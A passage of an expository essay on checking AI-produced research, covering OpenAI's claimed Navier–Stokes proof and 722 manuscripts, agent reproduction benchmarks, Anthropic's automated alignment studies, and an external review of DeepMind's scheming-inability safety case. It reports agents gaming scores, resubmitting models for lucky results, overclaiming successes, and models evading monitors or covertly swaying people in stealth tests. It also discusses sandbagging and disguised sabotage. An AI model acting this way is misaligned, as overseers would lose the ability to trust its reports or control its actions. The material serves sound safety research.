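4. it answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize for the Navier–Stokes proof, but the institute doesn't accept direct submissions from anyone. It waits for the mathematical community to reach a view. If the institute then thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have awarded the prize before September 2028.

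The rules, adopted in 2018, don't mention machine-checked proof. They allow the institute to relax the publication requirements if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct, and a Lean proof might support such advice. But the kernel can't settle the fourth condition, which is a question of meaning, and the third requires people to have engaged with the argument. To judge acceptance, the institute may look at articles and books by independent researchers, discussion at conferences, and awards. In assigning credit, it may also consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and may include that work's author in the award.

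Because people can accept a result without examining it, the rules also require the solution to survive "rigorous examination" for the two years. That delay does little harm for a theorem, because hardly anyone needs to act on it in the meantime, but it would do much more harm for claims that inform urgent decisions.

### The 722 manuscripts

Some of the world's best mathematicians gave the Navier–Stokes proof close attention. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, also from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The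 average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs, but far from all. A company representative said that about 50% of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which takes the figure from Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). If full verification means a Lean proof of the main result, roughly half of the results had one.

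The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two took from it. It also revised 14 more. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign, so the faulty argument had presumably not been fully formally checked.

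Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, about 2%, had errors that someone found and fixed in one day, but this share is not an estimate of the overall error rate. The sign error also shows that some manuscripts depend on others. One mistake can therefore invalidate several, so the manuscripts don't count as 722 separate pieces of evidence.

Checked manuscripts deserve more confidence than unchecked ones, even though they came from the same model. Once a result is formalised, the main remaining task is to read the statement and definitions, and it hardly matters how many of the 4,000 problems the model failed to solve. The number of failures matters a lot for an unformalised result, because OpenAI will have removed only the wrong arguments it noticed.

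It is unclear who will check the rest. OpenAI says it found the errors in an internal audit, will keep adding corrections and formalisations, and will withdraw papers it can't fix. It consulted its advisory group on the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings. OpenAI also plans workshops and conferences where mathematicians can study the results. None of this obliges anyone to read any particular paper. If a referee spent 40 hours on each manuscript (an invented but not excessive figure), checking them all once would take more than 14 years of full-time work. The Association for Human Mathematics, which has urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, called the release "a demonstration of power", according to Fakti.bg.

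The objection has some force, because OpenAI chose to publish before it had finished checking and so left much of that work to others. But OpenAI can reduce that work more easily than anyone else. GPT-6 Astra formalised a 166-page proof in under a day, so the company could probably formalise many more of these results, and wait to publish each of the others until it has either a Lean proof or an expert willing to read it.

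### Whether an unsurveyable proof gives knowledge

Philosophers first had to deal with proofs that nobody could read in the 1970s. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which they checked by computer over more than 1,000 hours. Thomas Tymoczko's *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) argued that this was a new kind of mathematics. His argument goes roughly as follows:

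1. To know a theorem by proof, mathematicians must be able to survey the proof, meaning that they can read it through and check it for themselves.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof, because it is too long.
3. Mathematicians accept that part because they believe that a reliable machine ran a sound program. In effect they rely on the result of an experiment.
4. Experiments give empirical evidence, which is fallible in a way that a surveyed proof is not supposed to be.
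5. So mathematicians do not know the four-colour theorem in the way they know other theorems.

Tymoczko thought that accepting the four-color theorem meant changing what "proof" means, but he did not ask anyone to doubt the theorem. Someone who refuses to change the meaning would conclude instead that the theorem is not mathematical knowledge.

Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story about Martian mathematicians. The greatest of them, Simon, proves many results that the others can follow. Later he announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the others accept them because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko compared the appeal to a computer with the appeal to Simon. The story fits an unformalised proof by a language model better than it fits Appel and Haken's proof, because their program at least did one specified task that others could inspect.

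Paul Teller, in *Computer Proof* (1980), rejected the first premise. He held that people survey an argument to find out whether it is a proof, and that surveying is not part of what makes it one. A computer gives them another way to find out, so the meaning of "proof" stays the same. This seems right about correctness, since a valid argument is still valid when it is too long to read.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), disputed the contrast in the fourth premise. Ordinary proofs also contain calculations, and a mathematician who relies on a calculation trusts that somebody did it correctly. Hardwig's point about physicists applies here too. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, a basic family of objects in algebra, fills thousands of pages written by about a hundred authors, and most mathematicians who use it have read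 very little of it.

The history of the four-colour theorem also makes surveying a proof look less reliable. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a short proof that any competent mathematician could survey, but it was wrong, and Percy Heawood found the error only eleven years later.

Formalisation later weakened the third premise. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole theorem, including the computer's cases, in a proof assistant then called Coq. People still can't survey every step, but specialists can read the proof assistant's kernel, and anyone can rerun the check on another machine. Readers still need some empirical trust, because hardware can fail and kernels can have bugs, but much less than Appel and Haken originally asked for, and arguably less than a long human proof requires.

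Only one part of Tymoczko's argument survives, the claim that belief in a machine-checked theorem rests partly on empirical evidence and could in principle be mistaken. The theorem can still count as established, since every established claim is open to correction. The argument doesn't really apply to the Navier–Stokes proof, which is badly written but short enough to read. Lei and Ren worked through it in under three months.

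### Referees who stopped short of certainty

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, assigned twelve referees. After several years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published the proof in 2005.

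Few papers have had such thorough peer review, and it still left a gap that more reading was unlikely to close. Hales had already started a project to formalise the whole proof, which took more than twenty people and finished in 2014. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, by Hales and colleagues, appeared in 2017. While formalising the proof, they corrected several errors in the original text, none of them fatal. The referees' 99% certainty was therefore a fair judgement, but nobody could have known that without the formal proof.

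Experts understood the proof of the Kepler conjecture years before they could be certain it was correct. With OpenAI's proof, certainty came first, in 17 hours, and understanding followed some weeks later. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's achievement, because GPT-6 Astra could draw on a decade of improvements to proof assistants and their libraries. Still, formalisation has gone from the last and slowest stage of checking a proof to one of the first.

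### Correctness, understanding and usefulness

People want at least three things from a proof: to know that the theorem is true, to see why it is true, and to get something they can use in later work. A proof can supply any of these without the others. Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem was wrong, but it was easy to understand and useful. Heawood adapted it to show that five colours are enough for any map, and Appel and Haken built on its method almost a century later.

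Mathematicians who complain about AI proofs mostly want understanding. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, describes the primary goal of mathematics as expanding human understanding. William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), wrote that the four-colour controversy had little to do with doubt about the theorem and much to do with the wish to understand why it is true. If Harris and Thurston are right about the goal, a Lean proof of an unreadable argument gives mathematicians only part of what they want.

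That doesn't make understanding a condition of knowing that a theorem is true. An engineer can rely on a theorem without seeing the proof, and mathematicians do the same outside their own specialities. But understanding protects against one error that the kernel can't detect, because someone who knows why a theorem holds will probably notice if its formal statement doesn't match it. In the twin-prime example, anyone who followed the proof would see at once that it never used the fact that the two primes are close together. This protection matters even more for a safety argument that humans cannot follow, because nobody has a precise formal statement of "safe enough" for a kernel to check.

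If later researchers need only the theorem, a proof just has to be correct to be useful. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) examines whether its conditions for smooth flow are consistent with breakdown under a force, and for that purpose it matters mainly that such a breakdown exists. More often, the methods are more useful than the theorem. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into Navier–Stokes would probably yield new tools for understanding complicated flows, which could improve models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. Knowing only that a specially designed force can make smooth flow break down is of little use to an aircraft designer.

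The need for human understanding may also shrink if AI systems do more of the later work. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) appeared in the same month as OpenAI's proof and cites it. According to its declaration on AI use, GPT Astra helped develop and check the mathematical arguments. A model might be able to build on a proof that people find unreadable, and another model could build on the result. If every proof in the chain is formalised, the theorems could all be correct and useful while fewer and fewer people could explain why any of them is true.

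## Testing AI-run research by reruns, fresh tests and expert graders

To confirm an experimental result, someone has to rerun the experiment or test the result on cases that weren't used to produce it. A formalised proof needs neither, because Lean can check it from its text alone.

### What a rerun, a replication and a held-out test can show

The agent from earlier claimed that an extra training step halves the rate at which a chatbot makes up citations. Other people could test this claim in three ways.

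- They could rerun the study with the same code and data, which researchers call reproduction. If the numbers match, the code really does produce the result in the report.
- They could replicate it with new data, by writing new questions and training the chatbot again. If the reduction recurs, it probably didn't depend on the original questions or on luck in the first run.
- They could apply a held-out test, which the agent could not see or optimise against while working. For instance, someone writes a set of questions before the agent starts and keeps them locked away until it has finished. A good score then suggests that the agent did more than fit its method to the questions it knew.

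A rerun can succeed even when the study's design is flawed. In the example, some test questions had leaked into the training data, so rerunning the same code on the same data would show the rate halving every time. A rerun would also repeat an unfair comparison or a badly chosen measure. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), by Alizadeh and colleagues, therefore treats reproducing results as a minimal but necessary test of whether AI systems can reliably take part in science.

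Re-implementation goes a little further than a rerun. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild social-science analyses from the original data and a description of the methods, without the authors' code. This can expose a programming error that a rerun would repeat, but not a fault in the data. A match is also weaker evidence if the agent already knows the reported results. Alizadeh and colleagues warn that an agent with access to the paper may choose its analysis to fit them.

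Held-out tests become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose 150 methods would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and researchers try them all on the same 200 questions. If the methods' errors are independent, the best one will score about 79% by luck. On a fresh test, it would score about 70%.

### How well agents rerun published work

Agents have become very good at rerunning studies whose code is known to work. In *CORE*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues introduced a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. In 2024 their best agent solved 22.2% of the hardest tasks. On their results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, they have since declared the benchmark solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better using Anthropic's Claude Code.

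Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then went through the agents' logs. They found 15 errors in the 45 original tasks, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer already in a file. These faults had been hard to notice while agents were too weak to reach them. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%. Agents did about as well on 19 tasks mostly from other fields, including physics and engineering.

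The software around the model can determine whether such a rerun succeeds. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks with one set of tools and 51.3% with another. The agents' own confidence was nearly useless as a guide to whether they were right. In repeated runs they succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and no agent's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance.

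The benchmark includes only papers whose code somebody had already confirmed to work. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 with whatever their authors had released. Before any agent started, they chose a central result for each paper and set a margin of error and a computing budget. An AI auditor graded the logs and outputs, treating the agent's own report as unverified.

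| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Share reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run the experiment | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code as well | 15% |

These figures don't show what the strongest models can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini due to their cost. Each agent also tried each paper only once. Of the models tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 performed best. Unsuccessful attempts used an average of 29% of their budgets, so lack of computing power doesn't explain the failures. The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 attempts, was to rebuild a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

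Again, the agents' own verdicts were unreliable. They claimed 128 successes, but the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed only 19 of its 27 confirmed successes. The auditor also makes mistakes, though its verdicts agreed fairly well with human graders who scored the same runs without seeing its scores.

A failed attempt is only weak evidence that the paper is wrong. In 76 cases the agent followed the method faithfully and still did not get the published number. No person had tried to reproduce the papers on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues could not separate the agent's errors from chance variation. If every paper in the first row of the table is correct, and a wrong result would never reproduce, then the best agent fails on 59% of correct claims, and a failure lowers the probability that a claim is correct from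 0.5 to only about 0.37. A success is much stronger evidence that the code gives the stated result.

Each attempt cost about $12. At that price, one attempt at each of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would cost about $65,000, assuming they were no more demanding than the sample. That is cheap, but at these agents' average success rate, more than 4,000 attempts would fail, and someone would have to explain why. People may do better by working with agents. In a small randomised trial by Nadgir and colleagues, researchers reproducing 20 papers finished about twice as fast with an agent's help. A fifth of the attempts without an agent ran out of time after three hours.

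The methods above don't check whether AI-written papers are correct. Salunkhe and colleagues describe MLReplicate, a project that graded 45 manuscripts from six automated research systems. An automated reviewer accepted ten of them. Human reviewers reported invented or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten. The project did not validate the underlying experiments.

### Agents on a problem with an automatic score

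Anthropic's weak-to-strong study of April 2026 gave agents an open research problem with a single number to improve. The problem is a small version of one that people may face one day, supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one, and researchers measure how much of its potential the stronger model reaches.

The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

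PGR = (strong model's score with the weak teacher − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5. A method that adds nothing to the weak teacher's performance scores 0.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of chat preferences. Their best result recovered 23% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.23). Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing findings. They recovered 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

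The comparison was uneven because the humans tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also worked a combined 800 hours, more than twice what two people could work in a week, even around the clock. But much of the advantage of agents is that they are cheap to run in parallel, and the extra hours alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The more serious problem is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score each time, although they never saw the test answers. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a validation set, which is data researchers use to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 may therefore come from choosing methods that happened to score well on that data. The agents also tried to game the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, though Anthropic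 says it detected and disqualified those entries.

The methods' results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers applied the agents' two best methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding.

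The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report shows that it had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect the method failed because they extracted the strong model's judgements crudely. That is possible, since they tried only one way of extracting them. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked on.

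Even a test on different data can miss a method's reliance on accidental patterns in the datasets. In mathematics and coding, some methods that relied on such patterns still did well on harder or later problems that the researchers had set aside for testing, presumably because those problems had the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend trying agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

### Several layers of testing

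Anthropic's next study, in August 2026, added more safeguards. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small open models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. These included deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method was limited to about half an hour of training.

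Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents' best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

Before seeing any result, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change afterwards. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code. The researchers could also count all 1,601 methods the agents proposed, so a reader knows roughly how many attempts there were for each success. Further tests ruled out different ways a high score could be misleading.

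| Test | What a good result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks, scored together | The method improved the score on only one test | It exploits something that the benchmarks share |
| A withheld benchmark | The gain is limited to the benchmarks that the agents optimised against | The withheld test is too similar to the others |
| A conversational audit | The gain depends on the format of a benchmark | The AI auditor overlooks some bad behaviour |
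| Larger models | The method works only on the model the agents used | It fails on much larger models, or after more training |
| Human proposals | Experienced researchers could easily have matched the result with one untested idea | They could have matched it by testing and revising |

The method that scored highest during the search also beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark for all ten failures. This is stronger evidence against overfitting for some failures than for others, because some withheld tests differed more from the scored ones. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in its input, the agents optimised against text-based attacks and the withheld test used an agent with software tools. For power seeking, the withheld test was just a different set of games from the same benchmark. In a separate experiment, optimising against a single benchmark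 produced a result that did not generalise, so the variety of the scored tests also seems to matter.

Chen and colleagues used the withheld benchmark once more to choose which leading method to put through the later tests, so it served as a validation set for this choice. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri, an auditing tool that had played no part in the selection. In a Petri audit, one model, the auditor, invents new situations and talks to the model under test over several turns, and a judge scores the worst behaviour. The chosen methods beat the untrained model for almost every failure and length of conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so the audit could miss the same problems as the Claude agents that designed the methods.

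The gains also carried over to larger models, which were 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. Anthropic's summary gives the largest ratio, which was for power seeking, while a chart in the paper gives 4.5, the ratio for deception. In the power-seeking test the larger model also came from a different developer, so that result is evidence of transfer between model families as well as sizes. But even the largest model in these tests had only about 14 billion parameters.

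For the human comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards for the reason given earlier.

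A chart in Anthropic's summary shows the agents closing 85% of the gap on deception and humans closing 20%, but this comparison needs care. The 85% is the agents' final result averaged over several runs, while the 20% is the average of six human proposals, good and bad. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

The summary also says that the fixes did not degrade the models' general capabilities, but the check for this only ruled out a large drop. A method failed only if the model's score fell clearly outside the range of statistical error. Chen and colleagues explain in their appendix that a drop of less than roughly 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

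A second AI monitor looked for cheating after the runs and confirmed it in 39 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases, the agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor was the same model as the agents, so 2.4% is best read as a lower bound. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation or pick out its lucky runs.

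The researchers also caution that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for what a model does in real use, and that some dangerous failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. They think their results may not extend to open-ended research, where there is no agreed measure.

In an early trial closer to practice, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was optimising the Petri score in this trial, so Petri could not independently test the result.

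### Open questions and expert graders

Many research questions have no score to optimise. In a paper dated August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues used shadow evaluations to study two such questions, each the central question of a paper submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike the data it was built for.

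For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for calling the model, and separate funds for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. The persona paper received 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the table paper 1 out of 6, a "strong reject".

The agents handled the engineering without human help, except for a fault in the software that ran them. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and completed hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but they abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. In the table study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could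 help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

AI reviewers had raised many of the same faults during the work. For example, the agent's own reviewing tool objected that failure with six hand-designed measures doesn't establish that nothing would work. It never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but didn't rethink the data or the design. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

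Part of the problem was that the agents treated all the objections in the AI reviews as similarly important. The reviews included the objections that the human graders considered most damaging, but among many minor ones. The agents therefore had good criticism but showed little of the uptake that Longino requires. It is also unclear how well the AI reviewers could tell good papers from bad ones, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

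#### How much two rejections show

Two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand, and their median forecast was that agents would produce an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions. At that rate, two rejections in a row would still happen 49% of the time. The result is strong evidence only against a success rate above roughly three-quarters. A further run on the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had most of the same failings. This makes it less likely that the fault is peculiar to one model, but the run did not test a new question.

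The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Either could have made them harsher. But they praised the literature surveys and found a few minor results interesting. Their main criticisms also matched those of the AI reviewing tool, which had only the finished paper and a review form. And both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection whoever wrote them. Knowing that an AI wrote the papers may have affected the exact grades, but it probably didn't make the graders rate good papers as bad.

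Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But several of them also reported the near-perfect reruns described earlier, so they seem willing to credit agents with success. A bigger weakness is that the design has no human comparison over the same period. The original authors took much longer than six days, and nobody knows how a capable researcher starting from nothing would have scored in that time. Independent experts could also grade human and AI answers to the same question without knowing which was which.

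### What an automatic score supplies

Agents did well in the two Anthropic studies, where software scored every attempt, and badly in the shadow evaluations, where someone had to judge what would settle the question. The agents in the shadow evaluations also probably faced a higher standard, because Kirgis and colleagues required a paper worthy of a top conference, while the Anthropic agents had to beat particular human baselines. With so few studies, it is hard to say how much of the difference in results comes from the scoring.

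However, the agents' behaviour suggests that scoring matters a lot. A caveat makes a weak paper easier to defend, but it can't raise a PGR. An agent with a low PGR has to try something else, and it can see from the score whether the change helped. The agents in the shadow evaluations got written criticism instead, and had to work out for themselves which objections required a fresh start. They had ample resources to start again, since both main runs ended with more than half of the API budget unspent.

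A known target isn't enough. The agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested had a published number to aim for and still failed on most papers, often because they chose the wrong experiment or never compared their rebuilt method with the paper. Those models were weaker, but they also tended to stop early.

In both Anthropic studies, people chose the question, the datasets, the measure of success and which tests to withhold. The agents in the shadow evaluations made these decisions badly. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. An automatic score can show that a method raises PGR, but not that PGR is a good guide to supervising a superhuman system. A safety decision would rest on the second claim, which is much fuzzier.

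Anthropic designed, ran and reported both of its studies, using its own models as the researchers. It has released the code, so other groups can repeat the searches and, more usefully, write new tests for the winning methods. The results will count as established only if they hold up in tests by people outside the company.

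## How outsiders review a developer's safety case

Outsiders can seldom test a safety case by rerunning it, as they can with Anthropic's experiments. Developers keep much of the evidence confidential, and the event that would refute the case outright is a disaster. External reviewers therefore spend much of their time checking whether the reported results, if accurate, would support the conclusion.

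### The parts of a safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model lacked the skills to cause severe harm by scheming, even if its goals were bad. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) sets out this argument and tests it.

The case concerns two skills, stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to act covertly and get around oversight. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and its ability to use that knowledge.

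| Part of a safety case | What it is | In DeepMind's case |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The statement that the system is safe, and in what setting | The model could not cause severe harm in a given deployment, even if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developer did not intend) |
| Sub-claims | Simpler statements that together imply the top claim | Severe harm would take both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, and the model lacks at least one of them |
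| Argument | The reasons why the sub-claims imply the top claim, or why the evidence supports a sub-claim | A model that lacks something necessary for severe harm cannot cause it |
| Evidence | Test results, records and analyses | Results from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness |
| Defeaters | Specific doubts that would undermine a step | The model may have done badly on the tests deliberately |

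The argument is valid because, if severe harm requires both skills, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it. DeepMind therefore needs only one of its two findings about the model to be correct. This is reassuring unless a single cause, such as deliberate underperformance (sandbagging), distorts both sets of results.

The branch about stealth goes roughly like this:

1. Ordinary company oversight has prevented all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their employers.
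2. AI systems will face oversight at least as strong, and they have no other advantage that makes up for a lack of stealth.
3. So a misaligned model would need top human-level stealth to cause severe harm.
4. Certain test tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would require.
5. Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse on those tasks than people do.
6. So the model lacks top human-level stealth and, by step 3, could not cause severe harm.

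One task requires a model to find an opportunity for subversion, then alter or delete the traces and avoid detection. Another requires it to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring program doesn't detect it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on both, which is evidence for step 5. But steps 1 to 3 are mostly about companies and how they supervise work, so a stealth test can't support them.

### Four person-months of review

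Barrett's review team had six members, who each worked about a day a week for three months, for a total of about four person-months. DeepMind clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that aims at "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The members first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. They then modelled the system, worked out how it could cause severe harm, and searched every step of the argument for reasons it might be wrong, which the method calls defeaters. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, because a developer's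 own staff tend to look for reasons to think it safe.

The reviewers had difficulty assessing the top claim because DeepMind's paper doesn't specify how much harm counts as severe. In related work, DeepMind had left that question to society. The reviewers had to set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The paper is also vague about which system the claim covers. DeepMind mainly tested the language model by itself. In use, the model would also have instructions, memory, software tools, permissions, monitors and people who approve its actions. The reviewers described such a system as having eleven components, and DeepMind's tests had examined only one of them. The other components can partly supply the skills that the model lacks. For example, a prompt may tell the model where it is running, and a series of steps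 that each look harmless may add up to something that no monitor flags. The paper also doesn't explain whether "internal deployment" means deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search.

The tests also provided weaker evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests are variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a job without changing a configuration file. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and that two others counted slightly against it. In one of the tests that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on tasks like these, but only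 weak support for the claim that it lacks the skills that would matter in use.

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already acknowledged. Those ten can still undermine the safety case, because DeepMind said the case would hold for the near future but did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The other ten cover matters DeepMind had not raised, such as what the wider system adds to the model's abilities.

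The members, especially the most experienced, noticed many of these problems on the first reading. A much shorter review might therefore have found most of the serious ones. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before going further.

The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had published it as research. The gaps matter much less if it was research. The reviewers praised DeepMind for open-sourcing its tests and for being unusually explicit about its argument, and they presented the shortcomings as typical of the field.

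### Whether accidents refute a claim about sabotage

The reviewers' most striking objection is to step 1, which DeepMind's diagram presents as an unqualified claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers give two cases in which ordinary oversight failed.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, though the headline of the news report they cite says the outage could cost "up to" £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. Knight's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for a severe incident, so only the CrowdStrike outage met it.

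A more basic doubt is that both events were accidents, whereas a scheming model would be trying to do harm. How much this matters depends on which version of the top claim is being assessed. The diagram's version covers severe harm of any kind. The reviewers understood that DeepMind meant it that broadly because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whatever the cause. An accident that oversight failed to prevent is good evidence against that assumption.

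In the text of its paper, DeepMind mostly makes a narrower claim, about severe harm through scheming. The accidents are indirect evidence for that claim. They show that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and do its damage before anyone reacts. A saboteur could try to pass off a similar change as an honest mistake, which takes some concealment but perhaps not exceptional skill. And if a single act does all the damage, catching the saboteur afterwards doesn't help much.

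But the accidents are poor evidence of how easily someone could do this on purpose. Companies make huge numbers of software changes and very few cause a disaster, so a saboteur would have to know which ones would. The accidents also have little bearing on slow sabotage, such as skewing safety research over many months, because the saboteur would have to stay hidden throughout. And oversight of employees works partly by deterrence, which can't prevent honest mistakes, so accidents may make that oversight look weaker against sabotage than it is. This last point offers little reassurance about an AI system, which has no career or liberty to lose.

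The reviewers mention a better counterexample only in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden with fictitious trades. Kerviel acted deliberately and covertly, and the loss was well above the threshold. He was trying to make money rather than ruin the bank, and people can disagree about how exceptional his concealment was. Still, he was a fairly junior trader, and the case suggests that "cannot" is too strong. DeepMind could instead claim that such harm is rare, but it would then need to estimate how rare it would be for AI systems that act faster than any trader and run in many copies.

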